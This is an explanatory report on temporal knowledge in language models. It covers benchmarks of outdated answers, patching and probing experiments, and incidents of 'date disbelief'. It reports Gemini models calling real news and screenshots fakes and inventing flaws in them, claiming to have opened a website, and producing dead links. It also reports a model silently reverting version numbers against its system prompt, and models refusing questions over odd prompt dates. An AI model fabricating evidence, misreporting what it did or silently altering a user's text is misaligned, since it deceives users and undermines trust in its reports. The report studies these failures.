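| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 481 | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 596 | 10.3% |

The rate rises down the table, but the models differ in training data and cutoff as well as size, so size may not be the reason.

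Conflicts account for only a small share of the outdated answers. In every model, the older name scored higher than the newer one on the plain question for 53% to 54% of all 8,746 records. Conflicts made up about 2% of those cases for the smaller Qwen and 13% for Llama. In the rest, the newer name failed the filter or lost even when the question included a date.

A rate of 53% is also close to chance, perhaps partly because of how the records work. One record covers the change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as French president in 2012. The plain question asks who the head of state is, but the test compares only those two names, leaving out Emmanuel Macron, president since 2017. For such a record, the test shows which of two former presidents the model ranks higher, which isn't quite the same as giving an outdated answer.

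Adding the date also switched some records from the newer name to the older one. With the smaller Qwen, the newer name led on 47.0% of all records under the plain question and 47.5% under the dated one. Since 2.4% of records switched to the newer name, about 1.9% must have switched to the older one. With Llama, 7.3% switched to the newer name and about 2.8% to the older. If the new wording had only disturbed close scores at random, roughly as many records would have switched each way. The smaller Qwen's results are close to that, so many of its apparent conflicts could be noise, though these figures are from before the filter, which removed about half of them. Llama's excess of switches to the newer name is much harder to explain as noise.

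### What a date in the question changes

The definition of a conflict includes the cue "As of [date]", so that cue works on every conflict. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested a different wording, putting "In [date]:" before the plain question. The newer name scored higher in 61.4% of the smaller Qwen's 101 conflicts, 78.2% of the larger one's 248, 79.4% of Mistral's 481 and 80.5% of Llama's 596. An instruction to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked in only 15% to 42% of conflicts. A specific date may help more because a base model has no present date to attach to the word "current".

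These results come from comparing the scores of two given names. When the models wrote their own answers, the date prefix produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of the conflicts set aside for testing. Base models often continue a question without answering it, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." With the larger Qwen, the prefix lowered the share of newer names from 21% to 15% and raised the share of older ones from 10% to 26%, though in a sample of only 39. Hossain and colleagues left out models with chat training because that training would obscure what the weights hold. Most people use chat-trained models, which usually do answer the question.

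The date in the experiment also always fell within the newer holder's term, an advantage that a real service lacks. In the agency case, a system prompt written in October 2026 would give that date, which is later than anything in the model's training text. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether such a date also makes a model favor the latest name it knows. Van Adrichem and colleagues' attempts to change verb tense with a system prompt are a reason for caution.

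### Copying and shifting the model's internal state

Hossain and colleagues also intervened inside the models to find where the two questions lead to different names. Their first method is activation patching:

1. Run the dated question and save the list of numbers that the model holds for the last token at one layer.
2. Run the plain question as far as the same layer and replace its list with the saved one.
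3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see which name scores higher.
4. Repeat for every layer.

Patching at the best layer changed the answer from the older name to the newer one in 72% to 85% of conflicts. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, then worked across a band of 6 to 14 layers near the end.

This doesn't show that the preference is stored in those layers. At the end of the network, the list for the last token is about to be turned into probabilities for the next word, so copying it is close to copying the answer. This applies to Llama, whose best layer was its last. The Mistral result is more informative because patching already worked at layer 18 of 32, well before the final output.

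The second method adds the same shift to many questions. For each conflict, Hossain and colleagues subtracted the list for the plain question from the list for the dated one. They averaged these differences for each kind of post, such as head coach, and added a multiple of the average to the list for a plain question. For example, if the lists had only two numbers and two conflicts gave differences of (1, 3) and (3, 1), the learned direction would be (2, 2). At a strength of 2, the method would double this direction and add it to a list of (5, 1), giving (9, 5).

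Any large disturbance might change a close decision, so they compared this with a random direction of the same length, as (2, −2) would be here. The figures are shares of each model's conflicts:

| Model | Patching at the best layer | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
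| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The direction clearly matters in the two Qwen models, but in Mistral and Llama it beats a random push by only five and seven percentage points. The comparison also favors the learned direction, because Hossain and colleagues built it from the whole benchmark, including the conflicts they then tested it on. Directions built from separate training records changed 32% to 54% of the test conflicts, but they did not report a random direction for that test. The random results also show that in roughly a fifth to a third of conflicts, the older name's lead is so small that a random push can reverse it.

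Hossain and colleagues also built a direction without using the shift that a date causes. They computed it from the model's lists for plain questions, comparing records where the newer name led against known conflicts, which they had identified using the dated questions. It worked about as well as the original direction. They also added the original direction at an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, and it changed at least as many test answers as it did at the best layer. They conclude that the direction matters more than the layer. They offer the edit only as a research tool, since a date prefix changes more answers on all four models.

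### Why conflicts are hard to detect

A service that could recognize a conflict could add a date or run a search only when needed. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to pick out conflicts from the plain question alone. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They kept all records about one country, company or club in the same part of the data, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing the subject.

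AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen conflict a higher score than a randomly chosen record without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC was 0.47 for the smaller Qwen, 0.57 for the larger Qwen, 0.66 for Mistral and 0.60 for Llama. At the main threshold, the probe for Mistral caught 16 of 71 conflicts and raised 130 false alarms. The probe for the smaller Qwen caught 1 of 32. When the probe decided which questions to edit, the share of conflicts corrected fell to between 3% and 8%.

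Developers may not need a detector if they can add the date to every question. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the date prefix left the preferred name unchanged in 93% to 98% of records without a conflict.

Another way to look for conflicts is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers disagree. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) uses "intra-memory conflict" to mean uncertainty and instability caused by contradictory versions of a fact in the training data. This term is broader than "parametric temporal conflict" because it includes disputed facts and doesn't require the older version to win.

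Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, measured it with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a second model to group answers with the same meaning. The probability of a group, *p*(*g*), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. For *V* groups, the semantic entropy is

−(1/*V*) × [log *p*(*g*₁) + … + log *p*(*g*ᵥ)]

Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.5 and D a probability of 0.3. Its semantic entropy is (0.69 + 1.20)/2, or about 0.95. A model that answers only C, with a probability of 0.9, has an entropy of 0.11. A model with no information about the agency that gives five names at 0.05 each has an entropy of 3.0, which is higher than that of the model with the conflict. High entropy can therefore result from missing information as easily as from conflicting information.

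The results were unclear. Without any supporting text, facts that change had higher entropy than fixed facts in two of three models. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* and found slightly higher entropy for changing facts in all three. The difference disappeared or reversed when the models also received a passage, and they saw no overall trend. They also found problems with the questions. Marjanović and colleagues had treated a fact as changing if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit, and 1,369 of the 2,495 "temporal" facts had exactly two. Some of those edits may have been corrections, and some of the questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that don't change.

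Dey and colleagues also used MuLan, a dataset that selects changing facts by the type of relationship. The models did much worse on these facts. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 26 out of 100 on them, compared with 51 on fixed facts with a single answer. Like the OLMo 2 results, these scores don't show whether a model never learned the newer fact or learned it but answered with an older one. The two datasets also led to opposite conclusions about how easily a retrieved passage overrides what a model learned about changing facts.

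*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) looked for a single part of a model that handles every conflict between facts, which a probe could then look for. The study trained four small models on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people, the training data included two versions that disagreed about a university or employer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model became confident in an answer early and uncertain again only in the last eight layers. A copy trained without the contradictions stayed confident.

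Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Pham and colleagues took the heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts and replaced their output with the output from the copy without contradictions. This switched the answer in 5% to 52% of the invented conflicts and 3% to 29% of those made by changing answers in Wikipedia passages. They think each version of a fact probably has its own pathway and the stronger signal determines the answer. That would help explain why one probe for hundreds of offices fails, though their search was coarse and could have missed a shared mechanism.

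### Attention heads that respond to dates

A date can change the answer only if some part of the model connects it with the right fact. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for that part with prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". They removed connections between the model's components and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

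log *P*(correct answer, full model) − log *P*(correct answer, connection removed)

They kept the connections whose removal caused a drop above a threshold. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the networks for dated facts and in none of those for fixed facts, such as the color of a fruit. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. They found two in Llama 2 7B and one each in Qwen 1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini, then switched them off:

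| Model | Dated facts, before and after | Fixed facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The figures are average probabilities of the correct answer. Without the heads, the models got worse only at recalling dated facts, but they kept most of that ability, so other parts must also contribute. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to descriptions such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which suggests that they react to more than digits.

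Park and colleagues also corrected some answers by strengthening an attention head. They saved its output from prompts the model answered correctly for a given year and added it to a prompt where the model had confused the year. In one example, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012.

The prefix "In [date]:" could plausibly bring up D's name through these attention heads. But Hossain and colleagues did not separate attention heads from the rest of each layer, so nobody has shown that their date prefix works this way. A plain question about who the current head is contains no year for such an attention head to use.

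### Whether older facts win by being more common

Hossain and colleagues suggest that older facts may win because they appeared more often in the training data. If writers produced 100 pages a month naming the current head of the second agency, 6,200 pages would name C, who held office for 62 months, and 2,200 would name D, who had held it for 22 months at the cutoff. The training data would include plenty of text about D, but C's name would appear almost three times as often.

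Related findings fit this idea, though none compares an old fact with its replacement. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models recall frequent facts better, although frequency alone did not determine which facts they learned or forgot. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the more common a subject was, the more often models gave a memorized answer instead of a contradicting one in the prompt. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did worse on recent subjects in a French trivia test, and suggests this may be because encyclopedias and textbooks repeat older facts.

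The evidence from Hossain and colleagues' own benchmark is mixed. Before the filter, conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 7% to 24% of records depending on the model. Those offices are among the most written about, but they are also the ones for which a model is most likely to have both names stored. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021, recent enough for the older name to have had more time to accumulate in the training text.

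The results from the two Qwen models are harder to explain by page counts alone. The models share training data, so the same names should be more common for both. Yet only 38 of the smaller model's roughly 210 unfiltered conflicts were also conflicts in the larger one. That is about five times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the smaller model's conflicts still can't be explained by anything the models have in common. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in close scores, and some from facts that only the larger model learned.

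Hossain and colleagues tested the idea only indirectly, by comparing different models, and did not yet study one model at successive points in its training, which they left for later work. With an open model such as OLMo 2, researchers could also count how often each office appears with each holder's name in the training text. If frequency is the cause, the older name should lose its advantage as the two counts get closer, even when its holder left office years ago.

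## Why some models reject true reports about the present

When the model wrongly names C as head of the second agency, D's name is already in its weights. But its only information about B is the newspaper profile that the search tool found, so to answer correctly it has to follow a page that contradicts its memory. Models often do this without difficulty, but sometimes they answer from memory anyway or reject the page as fake.

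### When models follow a page over their own memory

Some early studies of these conflicts found that models stick to what they learned, especially about familiar subjects, while others found that they follow a page if its argument is coherent. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from the tasks the studies used. Most asked models to answer questions from a passage, so the right answer was always the one in the passage. In other tasks, such as checking a claim, a model should also use what it already knows.

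Sun and colleagues first established what each model believed. They counted a belief only if the model gave the same answer to several wordings of a question and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If a model believed that a boulder from an asteroid had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction credited the planet's gravity and the implausible one credited a dance party. The model then had to do one of five things:

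- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from memory alone and ignore the passage
- give both the passage's answer and the remembered one
- answer from two passages that contradict each other, with no instruction about which to trust

Contradictions had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the other tasks. When told to use only the passage, all six models did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. The gap between agreeing and implausible passages was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the test, at about 31 percentage points. When told to use only its memory, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of answers right when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. So GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the source it was supposed to ignore, whether that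 was the passage or its memory.

A user who asks who heads the agency doesn't say which of these tasks applies. The task with two passages comes closest to this situation, and the highest score on it was 60.9 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67.1 when it was implausible. To do well, a model had to report both answers and explain the contradiction. That is the right response to a dispute, but when a new person has taken office, the dates show which answer is current. Sun and colleagues did not test how models use dates.

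The memory-only result still suggests how date disbelief could begin. Absurd passages, such as the one about a dance party on Phobos, influenced GPT-5.2 much less than plausible ones. That party would be absurd in any year, but a routine newspaper profile from May 2026 could also look absurd to a model that takes the present to be December 2025.

When Sun and colleagues repeated a passage several times, models relied on it about as much as, or more than, when it came with an explanation of why the old belief was wrong. Several search results naming B may therefore work better than one. The profile could make updating harder, because it probably mentions A as the previous head. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues in which models updated their answers fairly reliably from real documents, but less reliably if the old answer appeared anywhere in the text.

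What a model learned in training can also affect how it grades answers. Sun and colleagues measured agreement between graders on a sample of 50, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human graders agreed with each other at 0.90 and with GPT-4o at 0.79. In one case, GPT-4o marked an answer about toothache wrong because the advice in it was false, even though the answer matched the passage. An old model grading answers about recent events could similarly mark a correct answer wrong because it contradicts what the model learned.

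### Gemini and the year 2025

Date disbelief goes further than trusting memory over a page, as several users of Gemini have found.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, the model insisted that the year was 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realized that the model's search tool was off. Once the tool was on, the model confirmed the same headlines, including the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologized that its "internal clock was wrong".

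The model received the same news twice, first from a user and then from a search tool. Some caution about a user's screenshots is reasonable, because people can fake them. But if these images were real, they contained no signs of forgery. The model seems to have decided from the date that they were fake and then invented the flaws.

Earlier versions of Gemini had the same problem. *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 insisted that it was May 2024. When the user gave the real date, 29 March 2025, the model began talking about a hypothetical future. The user then linked to a website that shows the date, and the model claimed that it had opened the site and that the date there was May 2024. It called a screenshot of the user's phone hypothetical too.

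A model with a search tool can still reject true reports about the present. In February 2026, jefftk published extracts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro generates before it answers, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning noted that the search results came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". When asked about the leading language models, it treated real ones in the search results, such as GPT-5.2, as speculation about the future. In other extracts, it supposed that someone was testing it with an imaginary scenario, and it once took the correct date in its prompt as further evidence of this.

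The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, according to jefftk, so a test that checks only final answers would miss the problem. The extra reasoning still takes time and costs money.

Disbelief can do more harm when the date is part of the task. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul showed a Gemini model a picture of a computer log dated 2026, and the model took the date for a bug. Someone on the forum recommended putting today's date in the prompt. This probably helps usually, but the example from February shows that a model can treat the stated date as part of the fiction. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding agent when the agent offered to add links as references. The links didn't work, and the agent then explained why it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary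 Gemini app gave the user several current links.

These are individual reports about one company's models, and several come from that company's own forum. They can't show whether other models do better.

### Denying that Maduro had been captured

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of Wired's report. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or a hypothetical scenario. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Gemini did not make this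 mistake.

Wired called the false denials "expected behavior" because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) instead blames how the service decides when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR argues that if a company advertises live search and the service doesn't use it for an obvious question about current events, the product is defective. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that the system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

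CJR's evidence comes from repeating one question, and by 5 January there was far more news for a search to find. But the evidence shows that the cutoff didn't prevent a correct answer.

Even without a search, ChatGPT had no grounds for a denial, since its training data ended more than a year before the capture. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025" but still called the claims probably false. Unlike in Karpathy's case, a model that hasn't searched has no news page to reject. It has only the user's claim, which it treats as false because the claim doesn't match its training data.

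### Changing new version numbers back to old ones

Models can also reject new information without telling the user. In the forum post *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a developer describes using a small Gemini model to remove filler words and fix punctuation in speech transcripts. The model changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". The developer tried three versions of the system prompt, one of which began with an all-caps ban on changing version numbers, but the model obeyed about one time in three.

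The transcript example is one developer's experience with one small model. Cleaning up a transcript is close to copying, the one task in which Sun and colleagues found that contradictions had little effect. But the model also has to correct mistakes, and it can take an unfamiliar version number for one. This error could do more harm than an open argument about the date, because anyone who reads only the cleaned transcript has no sign that the model changed it. A model tidying the minutes of a meeting about the first agency could replace B with A in the same way.

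### How often models call recent papers fake

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave 12 models from several companies details of real and fabricated scientific papers and asked them to spot the fabrications without looking anything up. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 12.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 7.3%, almost the same as for older papers.

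Gemini 2.5 Pro was only moderately affected, although it belongs to the generation that kept giving the date as May 2024. A model's tendency to dispute today's date evidently poorly predicts how it treats recent documents in another task.

The false alarms may have little to do with dates. Kim and colleagues describe the models with earlier cutoffs as flagging everything unfamiliar, and a paper from 2025 is unfamiliar to a model whose data end in 2024. The two Claude models have later cutoffs, so they may have seen more of the papers. A separate test of whether Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title suggests that memory is not the main reason in that model's case, though Kim and colleagues consider this preliminary. Rewording the prompt also changed false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely affected the ranking of the models.

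Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced false alarms, but mostly because they more often declined to give a verdict, which is reasonable for a model that can't look anything up. Giving models access to databases increased false alarms. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose to about 3.4 times its earlier level, because the model tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. Databases are often slow to add recent papers, so a missing record is weak evidence of fabrication.

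### How a sensible calculation can go wrong

A model could come to disbelieve a true report through reasoning that looks sound. Suppose it considers whether the profile of B is genuine or fiction (which here includes fakes and tests). Before taking the date into account, it gives "genuine" a probability of 0.95.

The profile is from May 2026, and the training data end in December 2025. Almost no genuine documents in the training data have later dates, because people hadn't written those documents yet. The exceptions are things like schedules and misprints. Stories set in the future are more common. Suppose a genuine document has a 0.001 probability of having a date after the cutoff, and a work of fiction has a 0.02 probability. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real model.

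Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives

*P*(genuine | late date) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.49

The date alone has reduced the probability that the profile is genuine from 95% to about 49%.

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.001 is the wrong number. It describes documents in the training data, whereas the model is reading this one months after those data end. Most news that a search tool finds in October 2026 will be from after December 2025. If 90% of the genuine pages are, the odds become

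(0.95 × 0.9) : (0.05 × 0.02) = 855 : 1

This favors the profile too much because it leaves the figure for fiction at 0.02. Someone who writes a fake news story in 2026 will probably also date it 2026. If the probability of a late date is 0.9 for both kinds of document, the date doesn't change the odds from the original 19 to 1.

| Assumption | Late date if genuine | Late date if fiction | Odds that it is genuine |
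|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures from training data | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Genuine pages adjusted for later use | 0.9 | 0.02 | 855 to 1 |
| Both adjusted for later use | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 to 1 |

More evidence doesn't convince a model that uses the figures from the training data. If the model treats each page as independent, a second page from after the cutoff lowers the probability that the reports are true to about 4.5%, and a third lowers it to 0.2%. If it suspects that one person made up all the pages, the probability stays near 49%. Karpathy's extra articles and images would not have convinced a model that reasoned in either way.

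Real models don't seem to reason about dates this consistently. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt and gave six models tasks that had nothing to do with dates. When they swapped one ordinary date from 2024 to 2026 for another, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, though total scores barely moved. They then searched for the most disruptive date in any year. A date in 3846 lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 70.8% to 34.3%. Llama 3.2 3B's lowest score on the same test came with a date in 1941.

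Most of the two Llama models' losses came from refusals to answer. In the smaller model, these refusals depended partly on a line in the prompt giving its training cutoff. The 1941 date is clearly wrong, since nobody could have been using a language model then, but that is no reason to refuse a question about something else. The first days of 1970 and 2000 are just as impossible, yet they did no more harm than ordinary dates.

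### Four possible causes

The Bayesian example assumes that models reject new dates because their training text contains almost no genuine documents from after the cutoff. All models have this gap, so it can't by itself explain why some accept new dates more easily than others.

Reinforcement learning often uses artificial tasks, and a model trained on thousands of them might learn to treat anything odd as another exercise. Gemini's reasoning about imaginary scenarios is consistent with this. Context can also affect whether a model treats something as real. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model was much more likely to interpret evidence as coming from a real system when it was given each piece in isolation than when it was given the pieces in context, and that newer Claude models show less of this biased reasoning.

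A third possibility is imitation during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the example answers often come from an existing model. If those answers treat recent dates as doubtful, the new model may learn to do the same.

Finally, developers train models to resist deception, including instructions that attackers hide in web pages. A model that has learned to distrust strange claims may also distrust true ones, especially when they come from a user. This would fit Karpathy's experience, in which the model accepted the news once it could search for itself.

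Several of these causes could work together. For example, an artificial task in reinforcement learning might create the suspicion, and fine-tuning might then pass it on to later models.

### What happened when Google DeepMind changed the training answers

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published experiments on why Gemini doubts the current date. They gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026, then had another model check the reasoning and answers for doubts that it was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash expressed such doubts after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, but Olmo 3 did not after its own SFT.

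To find the cause, the team took 10,000 random requests from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and made four training sets that differed only in the answers. One used the original answers, which two other models had written. The others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The model learned date disbelief from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not from the original ones, and the results with the Chinese models' answers followed the same pattern.

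When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then looked at the 734 requests for which either answer mentioned a date, and treated these separately from the other 9,266:

| Answers to requests involving dates | Answers to the other requests | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
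| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (requests dropped) | Gemini | Yes |

Gemini's answers to about 7% of the requests were enough to cause date disbelief, and replacing them with Olmo's answers was enough to prevent it. But dropping those requests altogether made almost no difference. The team suggests that the model learns the behavior most strongly from examples involving dates, but that Gemini's other answers are also consistent with it, so the model still learns it without the date examples. Olmo's answers apparently gave the model something different to imitate. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting bad examples to get rid of the behavior.

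The team doesn't know exactly what in Gemini's other answers causes the behavior. The answers might contain doubts too mild for the filter to catch, or training on them might give a model a general character that includes distrust of new dates. The experiment also used Olmo's requests, so it doesn't show whether replacing answers would work as well in Gemini's normal training.

These results strongly support imitation as the immediate cause. They also show that gaps in the training text are not enough to cause the rejection, because the same base model accepted 2026 as the date after training on Olmo's answers. The gaps may still be necessary, since a model trained on many genuine documents from 2026 would probably accept the date, whatever answers it imitated.

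Reinforcement learning can't be the immediate cause in Gemini 3 Flash, which had the problem before that stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found more generally that two Gemini models scored much the same on safety tests after SFT alone as in their finished versions. One of those tests measured how often the models noticed they were being tested. But reinforcement learning could have produced the habit in an earlier model whose answers were later used as training examples. Google DeepMind notes that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher model has learned it, for instance through reinforcement learning.

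The team also switched the answers to 2,327 requests where either model had mentioned that it might be in a simulation. This affected date disbelief no more than expected from switching that many answers at random. If the model had mainly learned suspicion of tests from Gemini's answers, switching these examples should have had a larger effect. There is less evidence about resistance to deception. Switching the answers to requests that either model had refused had no special effect, but refusing a harmful request is different from doubting a screenshot. None of these experiments tested whether training against hidden instructions makes a model doubt real news.

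Models other than Gemini also doubt recent dates. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post quickly compared two of Google's open Gemma models with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and found that the Gemma models doubted recent dates, but "not much more than Qwen". The commenter gave no figures, and Gemma's training may differ from Gemini's, so the comparison doesn't contradict the main results. But it suggests that a similar habit can arise in another company's models.

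### Whether the newest models still do this

No published test of date disbelief seems to cover Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The lower false alarm rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are encouraging, but those models are several releases old, and the rates come from judging citations, which is a different task. In its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic addresses the mistake in the Bayesian example by telling the model that the present is later than its training data. But Gemini's reasoning in February shows that a model won't always accept a correct date in its prompt.

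Newer training data can also hide the problem without fixing it. Temso's *ai knowledge cutoff dates every major llm updated for 2026* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's four current models. Their training data includes many genuine documents from the first half of 2026, so they could pass a test on documents from those months and still reject one from December 2026. A fair test has to use documents from after each model's cutoff, which is harder for Gemini 4 Argon because Google has not published its cutoff.

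## Why models invent dates and backstories for new facts

A model that accepts the page about B can still get the rest of the answer wrong. The newspaper profile gives the day B took office, so the model only has to copy it. Many pages omit this date, and a model may then invent a backstory. Users are less likely to notice this error than a refusal to accept the year, because the name is right and the details are plausible.

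### What a model can make up about B

Suppose the search tool finds an undated biography on the agency's website instead of the profile. The biography describes B as the head of the agency and doesn't mention A. The model answers, "B has headed the agency since January 2026, when A retired. My latest training update included the appointment."

| Words in the answer | Support |
|---|---|
| B has headed the agency | The biography |
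| since January 2026 | None |
| when A | Partial: the training data named A as head in late 2025, so A probably came just before B |
| retired | None |
| My latest training update included the appointment | None: the model read about B during the conversation |

"January 2026" is an invented date. The claim that A retired is a joining story, which connects the old fact to the new one. The sentence about the update is a learning story, which explains how or when the model learned something.

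An unsupported detail can still be true. If the model picked a month at random from January to October 2026, it would choose the correct month, March, a tenth of the time, and the user couldn't tell that answer from the nine wrong ones. The model's story about learning the fact in training can't be true even by luck, because B took office after the training data ended.

The model could have given a useful estimate of the timing without inventing anything. Its training cutoff and the date in the system prompt indicate that B probably took over between late 2025 and October 2026.

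*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, has a category for questions about a text that lacks a necessary detail. "When did B take over?" fits that category if the model has only the biography, but "Who heads the agency?" doesn't, so a good answer gives the name and leaves out the date. A grader who checks only the name would give that answer the same mark as one with an invented date.

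### How a page loses its date

*Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (Yasuda and Ishihara, 2026) notes that search systems often split articles into passages and store them separately from the publication date. News writers also leave out time details that readers can work out from the date at the top of the page. In 97 articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, Yasuda and Ishihara found 303 time expressions with missing information, including 190 incomplete dates, such as "March" or "the 2nd", and 45 relative expressions, such as "yesterday".

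If a passage said only that B "took office on 1 March" and a model assumed the year was 2025, B would have taken office ten months before the model's training data end, even though those data name A as the person in charge.

Models can complete partial dates when they have the publication date. Yasuda and Ishihara marked the incomplete dates and asked GPT-4o to fill them in, which it did correctly for 99% of those in the Nikkei articles and 98% of those in a more varied set of online news. A search service could prevent many wrong years by keeping the publication date with each passage.

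### Google's AI Overviews and the year 2024

In May 2025, a Reddit user typed "Is it 2025?" into Google. AI Overviews, which puts a machine-written summary above the search results, answered that it was 2024. According to Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025), the day and month were right. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* describes an answer that gave the same wrong year and cited a Wikipedia article as support.

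Republic World's *‘No, It Is Not 2025’* quotes another version of the answer, which reconciled the two years by adding that it was already 2025 in some places, including Kiribati and New Zealand. This is true for a few hours every New Year's Eve, the only time when time zones put those countries a calendar year ahead of most others. The search results may have included an article about New Year celebrations, which would have given the model evidence for both years.

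The correct day and month are a clue to what went wrong. A model guessing a day of the year would be right about once in 365 tries, so this one probably had today's date from somewhere. It may have received the full date and replaced the year, or received a date without a year and filled the gap. Old pages in the search results could also have supplied 2024. Google did not reveal the cause, according to Futurism's *What Year Is It?*

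Google soon said it had fixed the problem, but Schwartz still got the wrong year about a tenth of the time (*Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*). One answer denied that it was 2025, then gave the current year as 2025 "according to a calendar". Others cited "the provided information", although Schwartz had provided none. That phrase may refer to search results that Google gave the model and the user couldn't see, but the calendar is harder to explain as a real source.

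### Links to pages that don't exist

A model can also invent the evidence for a claim, as Google's coding agent probably did. The user writes in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that the links it gave as references for statements about a war all led to "page not found" errors.

It is unlikely that every link failed because its page had moved or disappeared, though nobody else can check because the post doesn't list the addresses. Models without a search tool are also known to invent links. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made up titles and authors.

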